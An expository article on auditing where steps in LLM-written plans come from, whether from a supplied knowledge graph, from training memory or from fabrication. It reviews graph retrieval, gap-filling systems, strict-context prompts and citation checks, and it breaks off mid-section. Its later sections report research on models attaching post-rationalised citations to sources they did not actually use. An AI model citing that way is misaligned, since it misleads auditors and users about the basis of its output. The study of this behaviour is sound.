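# Telling supplied knowledge from remembered and fabricated content in plans written by language models

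## How a model writes a plan from a knowledge graph, and what an auditor needs to know

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as named links between things, such as "this part fits that machine" or "this task comes before that one". A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Many systems combine the two by looking up relevant facts in a graph and placing them in the model's prompt, the text it receives as input. The model then writes an answer, a summary or a plan (an ordered set of steps meant to reach a goal).

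Combining a language model with a knowledge graph suits work where someone is accountable for the result, because an engineer can check each fact in the graph but can't check everything the model learned in training. However, that training still influences what the model writes when it is given a graph. Some steps in the finished plan may restate the graph, while others may be remembered from training or fabricated, and all of them are written in the same style.

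In an invented example, a manufacturer's knowledge graph gives six steps for replacing the seal on a small water pump: cut the power and close the valves, drain the casing, unbolt the cover, pull off the old seal, press on the new one, and refit the cover with its bolts tightened to 40 newton metres. A technician supplies this graph to a model and asks for a plan. The model returns eight steps, six of which match the graph. Another is to bleed air from the casing before starting the pump, which is sound general practice that the graph omits. The last is to run a self-test mode that the pump doesn't have.

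### From graph to prompt

A knowledge graph is a collection of triples, also called edges. Each triple consists of a head, a relation and a tail, as in (seal, requires, gasket). Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of more than 200 studies, define a triple formally as (h, r, t), where h and t are entities and r is a relation. The collection has no built-in sequence, so the order of a repair needs its own triples, such as (drain casing, precedes, unbolt cover). A torque setting also needs its own triple, such as (cover bolts, tighten to, 40 newton metres).

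Engineers can write triples by hand, but in many systems a model extracts them from documents. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes three phases: an AI model links the key concepts in a set of texts into a network, a retrieval step selects the relevant part, and a language model combines that part with the user's question. In the first phase, a model that builds a graph from pump manuals could add a link it learned elsewhere, and the graph would then mix content from the manuals with content the model remembered. MedGraphRAG, a medical system that Zhu and colleagues describe, keeps snippets of evidence so that every node and edge traces back to a source text.

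A large graph does not fit in a prompt, so the system selects a subgraph. HybridRAG, another system in the survey, finds the entities named in the question and takes their immediate neighbours. GRAG takes neighbourhoods that extend several links out, ranks them by similarity to the question, prunes the weaker nodes and merges what remains. The supplied graph is the part that reaches the prompt, and it can be far smaller than the full database.

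An auditor needs to compare the plan with the retrieved subgraph rather than the whole database, so the system has to save that subgraph at the time of retrieval. Suppose the manufacturer's database contained the air-bleeding step, filed under commissioning, but retrieval missed it. An auditor who compared the plan with the whole database would find a match and conclude that the step came from the graph, even though the model was never given it.

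The system then converts the selected triples into text. It can use a fixed template to turn each triple into a sentence, a technique that *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), an earlier survey, describes for indexing graphs. It can also leave the triples in brackets or join them into paths with arrows. Zhu and colleagues note that the bracketed form keeps relation types and paths intact and gives a person a chain to check, but it takes up more of the prompt and general-purpose models can have trouble parsing it. They add that ordinary sentences suit the models better but lose the explicit paths.

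Their example starts from the triple (Marcel Grossmann, introduced Riemannian geometry to, Albert Einstein). The sentence written for the prompt also mentions that Einstein applied this geometry in general relativity and that the two men collaborated. A reader cannot tell how many triples the sentence came from, or where one ends and the next begins. Some provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from, is therefore lost before the model starts writing.

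### From prompt to plan

Supplying a generator with retrieved material is called retrieval-augmented generation. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they paired a text generator of 400 million parameters with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They called the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, its parametric memory. Parametric memory now refers to whatever a model learned in training and holds in its weights.

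A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

P(Y | C, X; θ) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | C, X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

C is the supplied material, X the user's request, Y the whole response, yₜ its token at position t, and θ the weights. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Every factor in the product depends on both C and θ, and the model has no separate mechanism for taking one step from the graph and another from memory. When the model writes "40", the torque triple in the prompt has probably made that number much more likely, but it could do so only through the weights. No term in the formula stores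 a token's source, and the output doesn't label it.

The weights also supply the grammar, the tone and the ability to turn a bracketed triple into an instruction, so they contribute to every word of every plan. This is little help to an auditor, who needs to know where the content of each step, such as the action, the part and the value, came from.

The formula has a further consequence for plans. Each token depends on the tokens already written, so a made-up step becomes input for the steps after it. A plan that includes a self-test mode may go on to specify which light should turn green. Nor does an instruction to use only the graph cut off the weights. The instruction is more text in X, and it shifts the probabilities. (Some systems do the reverse and invite the model to add its own knowledge.)

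Lewis and colleagues found that retrieval mattered for the first word of a book title their system wrote, but that a model's weights were enough to finish it. The system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway from five retrieved documents. Because it treated the choice of document as a variable, they could calculate at each token how likely each document was to be behind the output. At "Sun", the document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* was by far the most likely. For the rest of the title, the probabilities were spread more evenly across the documents. They then gave the opening "The Sun" to a generator without any documents, and it completed the title from its weights alone.

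Even this design did not record what the model's weights contributed. The researchers inferred the role of memory from a flat distribution and confirmed it with a separate run. A system that pastes all its triples into one prompt, as in the formula above, does not even produce the document-by-document probabilities.

How much an answer depends on the supplied text and how much on the model's weights varies with the question. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index but only 12% with the 2018 index, so its answers mostly followed the supplied text. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, the system still gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained it. Those answers probably came from the weights,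 though the documents may have contained clues. All of these were short answers from a small 2020 model. A current model stores far more in its weights, and its training data includes many examples of routine repairs.

### Four questions about one step

An auditor who points at a step in the pump plan may want to know any of these:

- Did the supplied graph contain the step?
- Did the model use the graph to produce it?
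- Did the training data contain it?
- Is it correct?

The answers can come apart. Since the pump is invented, the table can simply stipulate them, which no real auditor could do.

| Step in the plan | In the graph? | Model used the graph? | In the training data? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the casing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tighten the bolts to 40 newton metres | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
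| Bleed air from the casing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run the self-test mode | No | No | No | No |

The row for draining the casing is hard to classify. Many repair guides say to drain a pump before opening it, so the model would have written that step with or without the graph. Because the graph also contains the step, someone comparing the plan with the graph finds a match for both draining and the torque, and can't tell from the text which came from memory and which from the graph. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with the capital of Germany. A model may take "Berlin" from a retrieved document, or it may already have the answer and then cite a document that agrees. The output and the citation are identical in both cases, so a citation can be accurate about the fact and still misstate where the model got it.

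The air-bleeding step is a remembered step because the supplied graph lacks it and the model reproduced it from training data. Remembered steps can be false, since a model can just as easily reproduce the torque for a different pump. The table's "No" under use of the graph slightly oversimplifies, because the graph may have prompted the step even though its content came from training. Lewis and colleagues concluded from the Hemingway case that retrieved text can draw out knowledge stored in the weights. Triples about draining the casing may likewise have made the model more likely to add a step for bleeding it.

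The self-test is a fabricated step, meaning one that names an action, part or value found in neither the supplied graph nor the training data. The training data surely includes self-test modes for other machines, but no source describes one for this pump. A single forum post in the training data that wrongly credited the pump with such a mode would be enough to make the same sentence a remembered error instead.

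Whether a step is correct is a separate question from whether it is in the graph and whether the model used the graph to write it. Suppose the manufacturer has switched to softer bolts and nobody has updated the graph. Following a torque step that the model took from the graph will then strip the threads.

An auditor needs to treat the questions separately because the remedies differ. If the model took a wrong torque value from the graph, correcting the triple should fix the error. But if it remembered the value from another pump's manual, the triple may already be right, and editing the graph will not help.

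### Agreement and cause

Researchers use the word "attribution" in two senses, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named separately in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that agrees with a statement, while contributive attribution identifies a source that helped cause the statement.

A corroborative test takes a source and a piece of output and returns 1 if the source corroborates the output, 0 if not. "Corroborates" can mean that the words match exactly, that the output is a fair paraphrase, or that it follows logically from the source. The test doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it. Support is corroborative because a source supports any statement it entails, whether or not the model used that source.

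A contributive test compares a particular model with a counterfactual one, trained on the same data minus the source in question, to find what changes. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source from the training data would turn the answer into "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the new answer no longer implies the old one. The source did not contribute if the answer would become "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing. Retraining a large model for every document takes far too much computation, so practical methods estimate the effect, usually as a change in the model's numerical error rather than in the meaning of its answer.

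Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data and discuss in an appendix how to extend the idea to material in the prompt. The counterfactual is easy to test for prompt material, by deleting a triple and running the model again.

The definition is hard to apply to the draining step. The graph supports the step, but the model still writes it when the draining triple is deleted, because it can produce the step from memory. By the counterfactual test, the triple contributed nothing. Trinh and colleagues object to this reading. They argue that a low score may mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already holds the same knowledge, and that a good method should still give a high score to a passage that supports a correct answer.

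Someone who needs to know whether removing a triple would remove a step needs the counterfactual reading of the contribution score. A corroborative test is enough for someone who only wants evidence behind the step. The same problem arises in the training data. If a thousand repair guides mention draining, removing any one of them changes nothing, so Worledge and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of groups of documents.

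### The source an outsider cannot search

Anyone with the saved subgraph can check whether it contains a step, and a pump engineer can judge whether the step is correct. Searching the training data should show whether it contained the step, but outside auditors almost never have that data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, 34 of which cover what goes into a model, chiefly data and computing power. Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none of the 34, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three. Models that anyone can download are not necessarily better documented. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release their weights but averaged 30 out of 100 on the whole index. At least one developer satisfied all 34 indicators, so this level of disclosure is possible. But many of the data indicators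 require only the five largest sources of each type, and an auditor cannot look up a plan's step in a list of sources.

The air-bleeding step and the self-test look alike to an auditor because both are missing from the graph and both sound plausible. An engineer can approve one and reject the other, which settles whether they are correct but doesn't show where they came from. If a web search finds a page that describes the step, memory is a likely source. An empty search proves little, because developers also train on licensed, synthetic and user data that search engines don't cover. Even a complete copy of the training data would show only that the text was there, not that it caused the model to write the step.

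Researchers face the same problem, because developers do not publish the training data of the models they release. Trinh and colleagues needed to know exactly what their models had learned, so they trained existing models further on documents they chose themselves.

That leaves indirect evidence, such as scores computed from the output, repeated runs or the model's internal state. Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a detector of fabricated steps scores the self-test above six of the other seven steps in the pump plan, its AUROC on that plan is 6/7, or about 0.86.

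Trinh and colleagues report much lower figures for telling supplied knowledge from trained knowledge. They assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with three passages from documents used in the extra training and three from documents the model had not trained on. To label each passage by source, they adapted four published methods that score how much each part of a prompt contributed to the output. All four had an AUROC of about 0.5 on two open models of 8 billion parameters.

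## How training knowledge fills gaps in the graph

Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, but a plan written from one still has to be complete. When the graph lacks a fact that the plan needs, the model can stop, leave out the step, or supply the fact from what it learned in training.

### A planning system that uses both sources

*Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) describes ARKNESS, a system that helps engineers plan work on computer-controlled machine tools by answering questions such as which drill to use and how fast to run it. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 4,329 triples from nine documents on machining, and the system stores each triple with a description drawn from the source text. When an engineer asks a question, ARKNESS finds the triples closest to it in meaning, can follow links to neighbouring triples, and adds the results to the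 prompt.

Hoang and colleagues describe their instructions as telling the model to use both its own knowledge and the retrieved triples, but the actual wording is looser. The model need not use everything supplied, should "focus on the most important information", and should let the knowledge help its decision "if there is any". A model that receives no useful triple can therefore answer from memory without having to report it.

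The researchers tested seven models with and without the graph. They report 155 questions in the abstract, but their counts by question type add up to 259. The graph raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, from 37% to 58% on multiple-choice questions about numerical settings. It added at most 7 points on multiple-choice questions about the documents' general content, where the models already scored between 87% and 94% without it.

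None of these scores shows whether an answer came from the graph or from the model's training. They measure whether the answer is correct or how closely it resembles a reference answer, not whether a retrieved triple contains it. Closed-book runs, which repeat the same question without the supplied graph, help with some questions. When asked for the diameter of a size 82 drill, all seven models gave a wrong figure without the graph and the right one, 0.0125 inches, with it, so the right figure almost certainly came from the graph. But when a model is right both times, its answer could have come from either source.

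Hoang and colleagues also deleted triples at random, leaving 25%, 50% or 75% of the graph, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. Accuracy on the numerical questions rose as the graph grew, so the models were using it. The averages don't show which answers stayed correct after the triples supporting them were deleted. The models may have remembered those answers or guessed them from the four options. Although ARKNESS is meant for planning, the tests used only individual questions, so no model had to write a whole plan.

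### Filling a missing edge

Gap filling is easier to follow in systems that work through a graph one link at a time. The model starts from an entity h and looks for a relation r. If no triple in the graph begins with that pair, the edge is missing and is written (h, r, ?). The model proposes a tail, and the completed edge joins the chain of facts behind the answer. In the pump example, a model might reach (refit cover, precedes, ?), find no matching triple, and propose "bleed air from the casing".

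*Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that deliberately fills gaps in a graph with the model's training knowledge. One example asks for the time zone of Apple's headquarters. The model searches the graph for Apple and selects (Apple Inc, headquarter, Cupertino). It then searches for Cupertino and finds that it is in California and next to Palo Alto, but the triple for its time zone is missing. The model therefore generates (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time). It does this several times to reduce errors, then picks the triples it judges most likely to be accurate. The system adds them to the same list of observations as the search results, and the model answers from that list.

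The system's log marks this step as a "generate" action, so anyone with the log can see which triples the model wrote. But the mark doesn't show whether the model remembered a triple or inferred it, because the prompt lets new triples come from the model's "inherent knowledge" or from reasoning over the triples already found. When asked where the Appalachian Mountains run, the system found several peaks in the range and generated a triple placing the range in North America. Xu and colleagues read this as an inference from the peaks, but a large model's training data surely also states the fact outright.

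The model's check on its own triples is weak for a similar reason, since it relies on the same memory that produced them. When asked for the mascot of Syracuse University's sports teams, the system generated "Orangemen", and this answer passed the check. "Orangemen" is a name for the team, whose mascot is Otto the Orange. The error looks remembered rather than fabricated.

With GPT-4, the system answered 75% of the questions in a multi-step test correctly when the graph was complete. It answered 60% correctly after the researchers deleted 40% of the triples that each question needed, and 56% with no graph at all. Memory alone could therefore account for most of the correct answers. When the researchers removed the generate action from a system running on Qwen 1.5, accuracy on the incomplete graph fell by only two points, so the model can evidently draw on memory in other ways too.

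The model can fill in facts from memory even when the graph is complete. With the full graph, the Qwen version still generated triples for 24% of the questions. In one case the system looked up Montreal, failed to select the relation that gives its province, and generated "Quebec". An auditor would find that fact in the graph, even though the model had supplied it from memory.

### Checking a proposed edge against text

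Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tried a more cautious approach. At a missing edge their system, TGComplete, searches a collection of Wikipedia articles, retrieves five passages by default, and has a model extract a candidate tail from them. It then computes two scores. The agreement score depends on how many different articles mention the head and the tail together:

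s_multi = min(1, n_sup / n₀)

Here n_sup is the number of such articles and n₀ is the number at which the score reaches its maximum. For the entailment score, s_llm, a model judges whether the passages establish the edge. It is 1 for yes, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for no. The final score is a weighted sum:

s_final = 0.35 × s_multi + 0.65 × s_llm

TGComplete accepts the edge if the final score is at least 0.5 and the edge doesn't contradict the graph, for example by giving someone a second place of birth. Otherwise it searches again, up to two more times by default, with a more targeted query and the same threshold. If those searches also fail, it leaves the edge missing.

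With these weights, a "yes" on entailment is enough for an edge to pass (0.65), but agreement alone is not (0.35 at most). An "uncertain" verdict contributes 0.39, so the edge still passes if the agreement score is about 0.31 or more. Kang and colleagues chose the numbers by judgement and did not tune them on test data. They acknowledge that the prompt for the entailment check does not exclude the model's own knowledge. A model may therefore answer "yes" partly from that knowledge, even though the check is meant to catch edges that come from it.

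The researchers compared TGComplete with Generate-on-Graph, both running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used two sets of questions, the multi-step ComplexWebQuestions and the simpler WebQSP, and deleted 20% or 40% of the triples that the questions needed. Each combination had 300 questions. Because the researchers knew which triples were missing, they could check whether a completed edge was correct. They also used a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, to check more strictly whether the text supported each accepted edge. The table gives the results for 40% deletion.

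| Measure | Generate-on-Graph, multi-step | TGComplete, multi-step | Generate-on-Graph, simpler | TGComplete, simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |
| Edges accepted | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Accepted edges that match a deleted triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Deleted triples recovered | 8.8% | 6.5% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Accepted edges supported by text, on the strict check | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
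| Rejected edges that were correct | none rejected | 24.4% | none rejected | 50.2% |

TGComplete accepted fewer edges than Generate-on-Graph, and a larger share of them were correct. The two methods did not differ detectably in accuracy on the questions, though samples of this size can't rule out a difference of several points. However, between a quarter and a half of the edges that TGComplete rejected were correct (last row). Among the edges it kept, the stricter judge found text support for fewer than one in five.

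The match rates probably understate how many edges were true. An edge counts as a match only if its head, relation and tail all agree with a deleted triple, so a true fact worded differently counts as a miss.

Kang and colleagues then ran TGComplete's check on the edges that Generate-on-Graph had produced. The check rejected 89% of them on the multi-step questions and 77% on the simpler ones. Of the edges that passed, 83% and 88% respectively still had no supporting passage, compared with 35% and 47% of TGComplete's own edges. Filtering could not make up for generating the edges from memory, since a system that looks for a source afterwards often fails to find one.

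### Why an unsupported edge may still be true

The researchers measured how often a correct edge lacks support by searching all 6,040 articles in their collection for any that mentioned both the head and the tail. The separate judge then decided whether the text established the edge. Between 76% and 96% of the correct edges had no supporting article, depending on the system, the question set and the share of triples deleted. Many of the apparent matches were coincidental. For instance, the edge for "English is spoken in Cyprus" matched only text about James II of Cyprus.

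For Generate-on-Graph on the multi-step questions, a narrower search that looked for both names within 50 words found no support for 96% of the correct edges and 96% of the incorrect ones. In that sample, the lack of a supporting passage gave no information about whether an edge was true. TGComplete's better match rate suggests that support carries some information when a system retrieves text first, but far too little to reject an edge that lacks it.

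Lack of support is even weaker evidence of fabrication, because 6,040 articles are a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. A correct edge that none of them supports may well restate something the model learned elsewhere. The search also missed facts that a reader has to piece together from several articles, and it did not cover other sources such as databases and the wider web.

Kang and colleagues also asked whether unsupported edges affected the answers. For each correct answer, they checked whether a path through the graph's remaining triples led to it. With Generate-on-Graph on the multi-step questions, such a path existed for 66% of the correct answers. Another 3% depended on an unsupported edge. The remaining 31% could not be reached through any edge, original or completed, so the model had supplied them directly. In three of the four combinations of system and question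 set, 95% to 97% of correct answers did not depend on an unsupported edge. For TGComplete on the simpler questions, the figure was 91%.

The researchers conclude that most completed edges are redundant, so abstaining reduces accuracy only slightly. That conclusion applies poorly to plans. A question has one answer, and several paths through the graph may lead to it. In a plan, someone will carry out every step, so a correct path elsewhere in the graph doesn't make up for a missing or mistaken step. The 31% also matters to auditors because even if a system checks every edge, the model can still draw on memory when it writes its final answer, where there is no edge to check.

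Deleting triples at random gives researchers a list of correct answers, but the gaps are artificial. The deleted facts come from Freebase, a large public graph of general knowledge, and many of them were probably in the model's training data. A gap in a manufacturer's graph is more likely to concern something that few documents describe, where the model's memory is less reliable. Random deletion can also leave questions that no system could answer. Kang and colleagues therefore added a test of 200 questions about recent facts. Both systems got only about 14% right, and the researchers consider their estimate of unsupported edges on that test only suggestive. They also tested only two models. A larger one would store more facts and might propose correct edges more often.

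### Telling the model to use only the graph

An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to use only the supplied material. Fasolino (2026) tested such an instruction in *In RAG We Trust?*, as part of an experiment on tampering with retrieved text. Fasolino prompted a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient.

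When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, even though it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs when it had no passages and was told to answer from its own knowledge. Under the strict instruction, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.6%, even with properly retrieved passages. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when given passages that didn't contain the answer.

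A strict instruction also prevents the model from using what it remembers to correct a false source. Fasolino altered names and numbers in the passages or inserted negations. Of the questions the model had answered correctly from clean text, it answered wrongly or declined to answer 0.4% when no passage was altered and 72% when three were. A strict instruction would likewise require a plan to use any wrong torque value in the graph.

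The 147 abstentions are limited evidence because they come from one small model and 37 distinct questions. Irrelevant passages also make a gap easier to notice than it is in the pump graph, where all the triples are about the right pump and only one step is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reports that instructions to abstain fail in small models when the passages are misleading, and cites earlier work in which strong models often made up an answer when the context was insufficient. *MemoReason* (2026) compared documents about real facts with fictitious versions of them. When a document lacked the evidence, models seemed slightly more likely to answer anyway if the facts were real, which would fit a fallback on memory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

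### When the graph and memory disagree

Whether a model follows the supplied text matters most when that text contradicts what the model learned in training. Some earlier studies found that models then kept to what they had learned, while others found that they followed the supplied text if it was coherent and convincing. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that much of this disagreement comes from the tasks the researchers set.

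The researchers first established what each of six models believed, keeping a question only if the model consistently endorsed one answer across several wordings and rejected the alternatives. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's belief, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it absurdly. They gave the models these passages in tasks such as copying out a sentence, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, or combining the two.

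Contradictions made little difference to copying, but when the models had to answer only from the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their training knowledge. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025 and the strongest in the study, scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The passage also affected GPT-5.2's answers when it was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its training knowledge and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it.

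Stricter wording did not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues compared the instructions "Try to answer based on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" on two small open models. Averaged over the tasks, the stricter wording raised one model's score from 46% to 49% and lowered the other's from 45% to 31%. Contradictions still hurt performance under both wordings.

These results seem to conflict with Fasolino's 147 abstentions, but a difference between the tests may explain this. Fasolino's prompt gave the model an explicit way to decline. Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for every task except copying, and the options included the model's remembered answer. A request for a plan is closer to their setup, because it calls for a complete sequence and a remembered step fits easily into one. If their finding about copying also holds for plans, a model should be fairly reliable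 when it copies a torque value from a triple into a sentence, but less reliable when it has to work out what the triples imply, such as whether a step still applies.

In the task of combining both sources, which resembles the ARKNESS instruction, the model had to use its own knowledge along with the passage and give both answers when the two conflicted. When the contradiction was plausible, four of the open models selected exactly the two expected answers in at most 0.5% of cases. A pump plan written this way would probably show a single torque value, so the technician would not learn that the graph and the model's memory disagreed.

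Filling a gap well also means working out how a supplied fact changes the relevance of a remembered one. If the pump's graph states that the casing vents itself, a model that combines the two sources properly will drop the air-bleeding step it remembers from other pumps. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested whether models can combine supplied and remembered facts, using yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked a question that also needed a fact from memory. One premise was that heavy rain causes a boy to eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves his health.

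The models scored 90% or more when the premise repeated something they already knew, between 60% and 75% when it added a new link, as in Timmy's case, and close to 50% when it contradicted what they knew. Yamin and colleagues found that the answers wavered between the stored fact and the supplied one. Newer models have since replaced both, and the premises were deliberately odd, so the figures may be too low for an ordinary repair. The results still suggest that a gap is riskiest where the machine departs from common practice, because the step a model remembers is then most likely to be wrong.

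### What strictness costs an incomplete plan

If the model follows a strict instruction, it loses good content along with the bad. The pump plan would lose the self-test mode, which the model made up, and also the air-bleeding step, which the repair needs. The graph gives the model no basis for keeping one and dropping the other.

Strictness can even make the model omit facts that the sources do contain. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used their benchmark *DeclineCraft*, which scores refusals and answers separately, to test a small model that other researchers had trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89% of the questions that its sources could not answer, up from 36% for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 44% of the questions whose answers were in the document collection. They also tried a context-only prompt from another benchmark, and models again declined many questions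 they could have answered. A pump plan from such a model might leave out the torque value even though the graph supplies it.

Checking each addition against documents, as TGComplete does, is less drastic, but it also discards correct material. The correct edges that TGComplete rejected were single facts from a general-knowledge graph, so the rejection rate for correct repair steps could be higher or lower. Losing a correct step would also matter more, because a repair can fail if one step is missing.

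The form of the refusal also matters. A model that replies "Not enough information" to the whole request leaves the technician without a plan, but shows that the graph has a gap. If the model instead returns the six steps in the graph without mentioning the gap, every step in the plan has support, but the technician refits the cover and starts the pump with air still in the casing, with no reason to suspect that the plan was incomplete.

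## Why citations and support checks miss the source

A developer who wants the technician to see which steps come from the graph can ask the model for citations. The developer numbers each triple in the prompt, and the model puts a triple's number after any step it takes from that triple. In the pump plan, the torque step should have the number of the torque triple after it, and the self-test should have no number. A separate program can check whether each cited triple supports its step. A pass shows only that the graph supports the step, because the model may have written the step from memory.

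### How a model cites

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark whose citation format many later studies use. In its basic version, the prompt contains an instruction, a handful of numbered 100-word passages, and two worked examples with citations. The model writes its answer and adds the numbers of the passages each statement cites. It generates these numbers like any other token, and no part of the software checks which passage influenced the sentence.

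Some systems add citations after the model has written its answer. In one version of ALCE, the model answers without seeing any passages, and a search program then finds the closest match for each sentence among 100 passages retrieved for the question. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design because they cannot reflect how the model wrote the answer.

It is harder to establish why a model adds citations as it writes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the activity from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured how strongly the model favoured a citation's opening bracket over a full stop that would end the sentence without a citation.

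Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names between the document and the question. In one example, the document gives Kampala as the capital of Uganda, and the question is about Uganda's capital. Swapping the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences, as it should have been if the model cited because it had taken the answer from the document. Amplifying the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the accuracy of the answers.

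From this, van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may produce citations in parallel with its answers. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not confirm that the two processes are separate. They also located the components in only one model, with one document at a time. If the finding extends to plans, a repair graph would make unfaithful citations easy, because words such as "casing" and "cover" appear in many of its triples.

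### How a support check works

The standard test of a citation goes back to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence s passes if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and can be part of a knowledge graph. The sentence has to make sense on its own, so "Tighten them to 40 newton metres" must first be rewritten as a full statement that names the bolts and the pump. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the source is right, so a step with an outdated torque value still passes if the triple it cites gives that value.

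Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Gao and colleagues write it as a function φ(premise, hypothesis), which returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it does not. For a statement s that cites a set of passages C, they define:

citation recall of s = φ(C, s), or 0 if s has no citation

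The passages in C are joined into one text for this calculation. A single citation c counts as irrelevant if it fails alone and the others succeed without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a statement with a recall of 1. Suppose the torque step cites both the torque triple and the triple that puts draining before unbolting. The torque triple is enough to support the step, so its recall is 1. The draining triple is irrelevant because it doesn't support the torque and the step is still fully supported without it, so the precision is one half.

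Like any corroborative test, the function does not check how the model produced the statement. If the model produces the draining step from memory and adds the number of the triple (drain casing, precedes, unbolt cover), the function returns 1, as it would if the model had copied the step from the graph.

The ALCE results show that a sentence can pass a citation check even when the model never saw the cited text. ChatGPT answered factual questions without passages, and a search program added citations afterward. Every sentence came from the model's weights, yet about a quarter passed the check (26.7% citation recall). Answers written with five passages in the prompt scored 73.6%. The two sets were almost equally correct, at 38.3% without passages and 40.4% with them. A plan for a routine repair might score higher than 26.7%, because its graph and the training data cover much of the same ground,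 but Gao and colleagues tested only answers to questions.

A model answering from memory tends to cite a source that agrees with what it wrote. This is why *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found entailment checks no better than chance at detecting remembered claims.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues separate the correctness of a citation from its faithfulness, which earlier work had often conflated. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, it must also cite a document that the model received and that had a causal effect on the statement. The model attaches a post-rationalised citation after producing the statement without using the source. Such a citation can be wrong, as when a model that already knows Germany's capital cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in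 it. A support check should catch that error, but it will pass a post-rationalised citation that is correct, as with the draining triple.

By this standard, a model that answers from memory should label the answer as such or omit the citation. Nobody can observe faithfulness in the output, so Wallat and colleagues derive conditions that a faithful citation would have to meet. For example, if adding irrelevant material to the prompt doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change the citation either.

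The researchers tested this condition on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to cite sources. The model answered questions from five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short phrase from a cited statement, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. If the citation moved to the altered document, they took this as a sign that the model was matching words rather than reporting a source.

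When the original phrase reappeared in a rerun, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document came from outside the retrieved set, 57% if it was retrieved but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else. The researchers did not measure how often the model would have cited these documents without the planted phrase.

### Adding a control to the probe

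In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with that comparison added. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. For each question, they gave the model five passages and told it to answer only from them and to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

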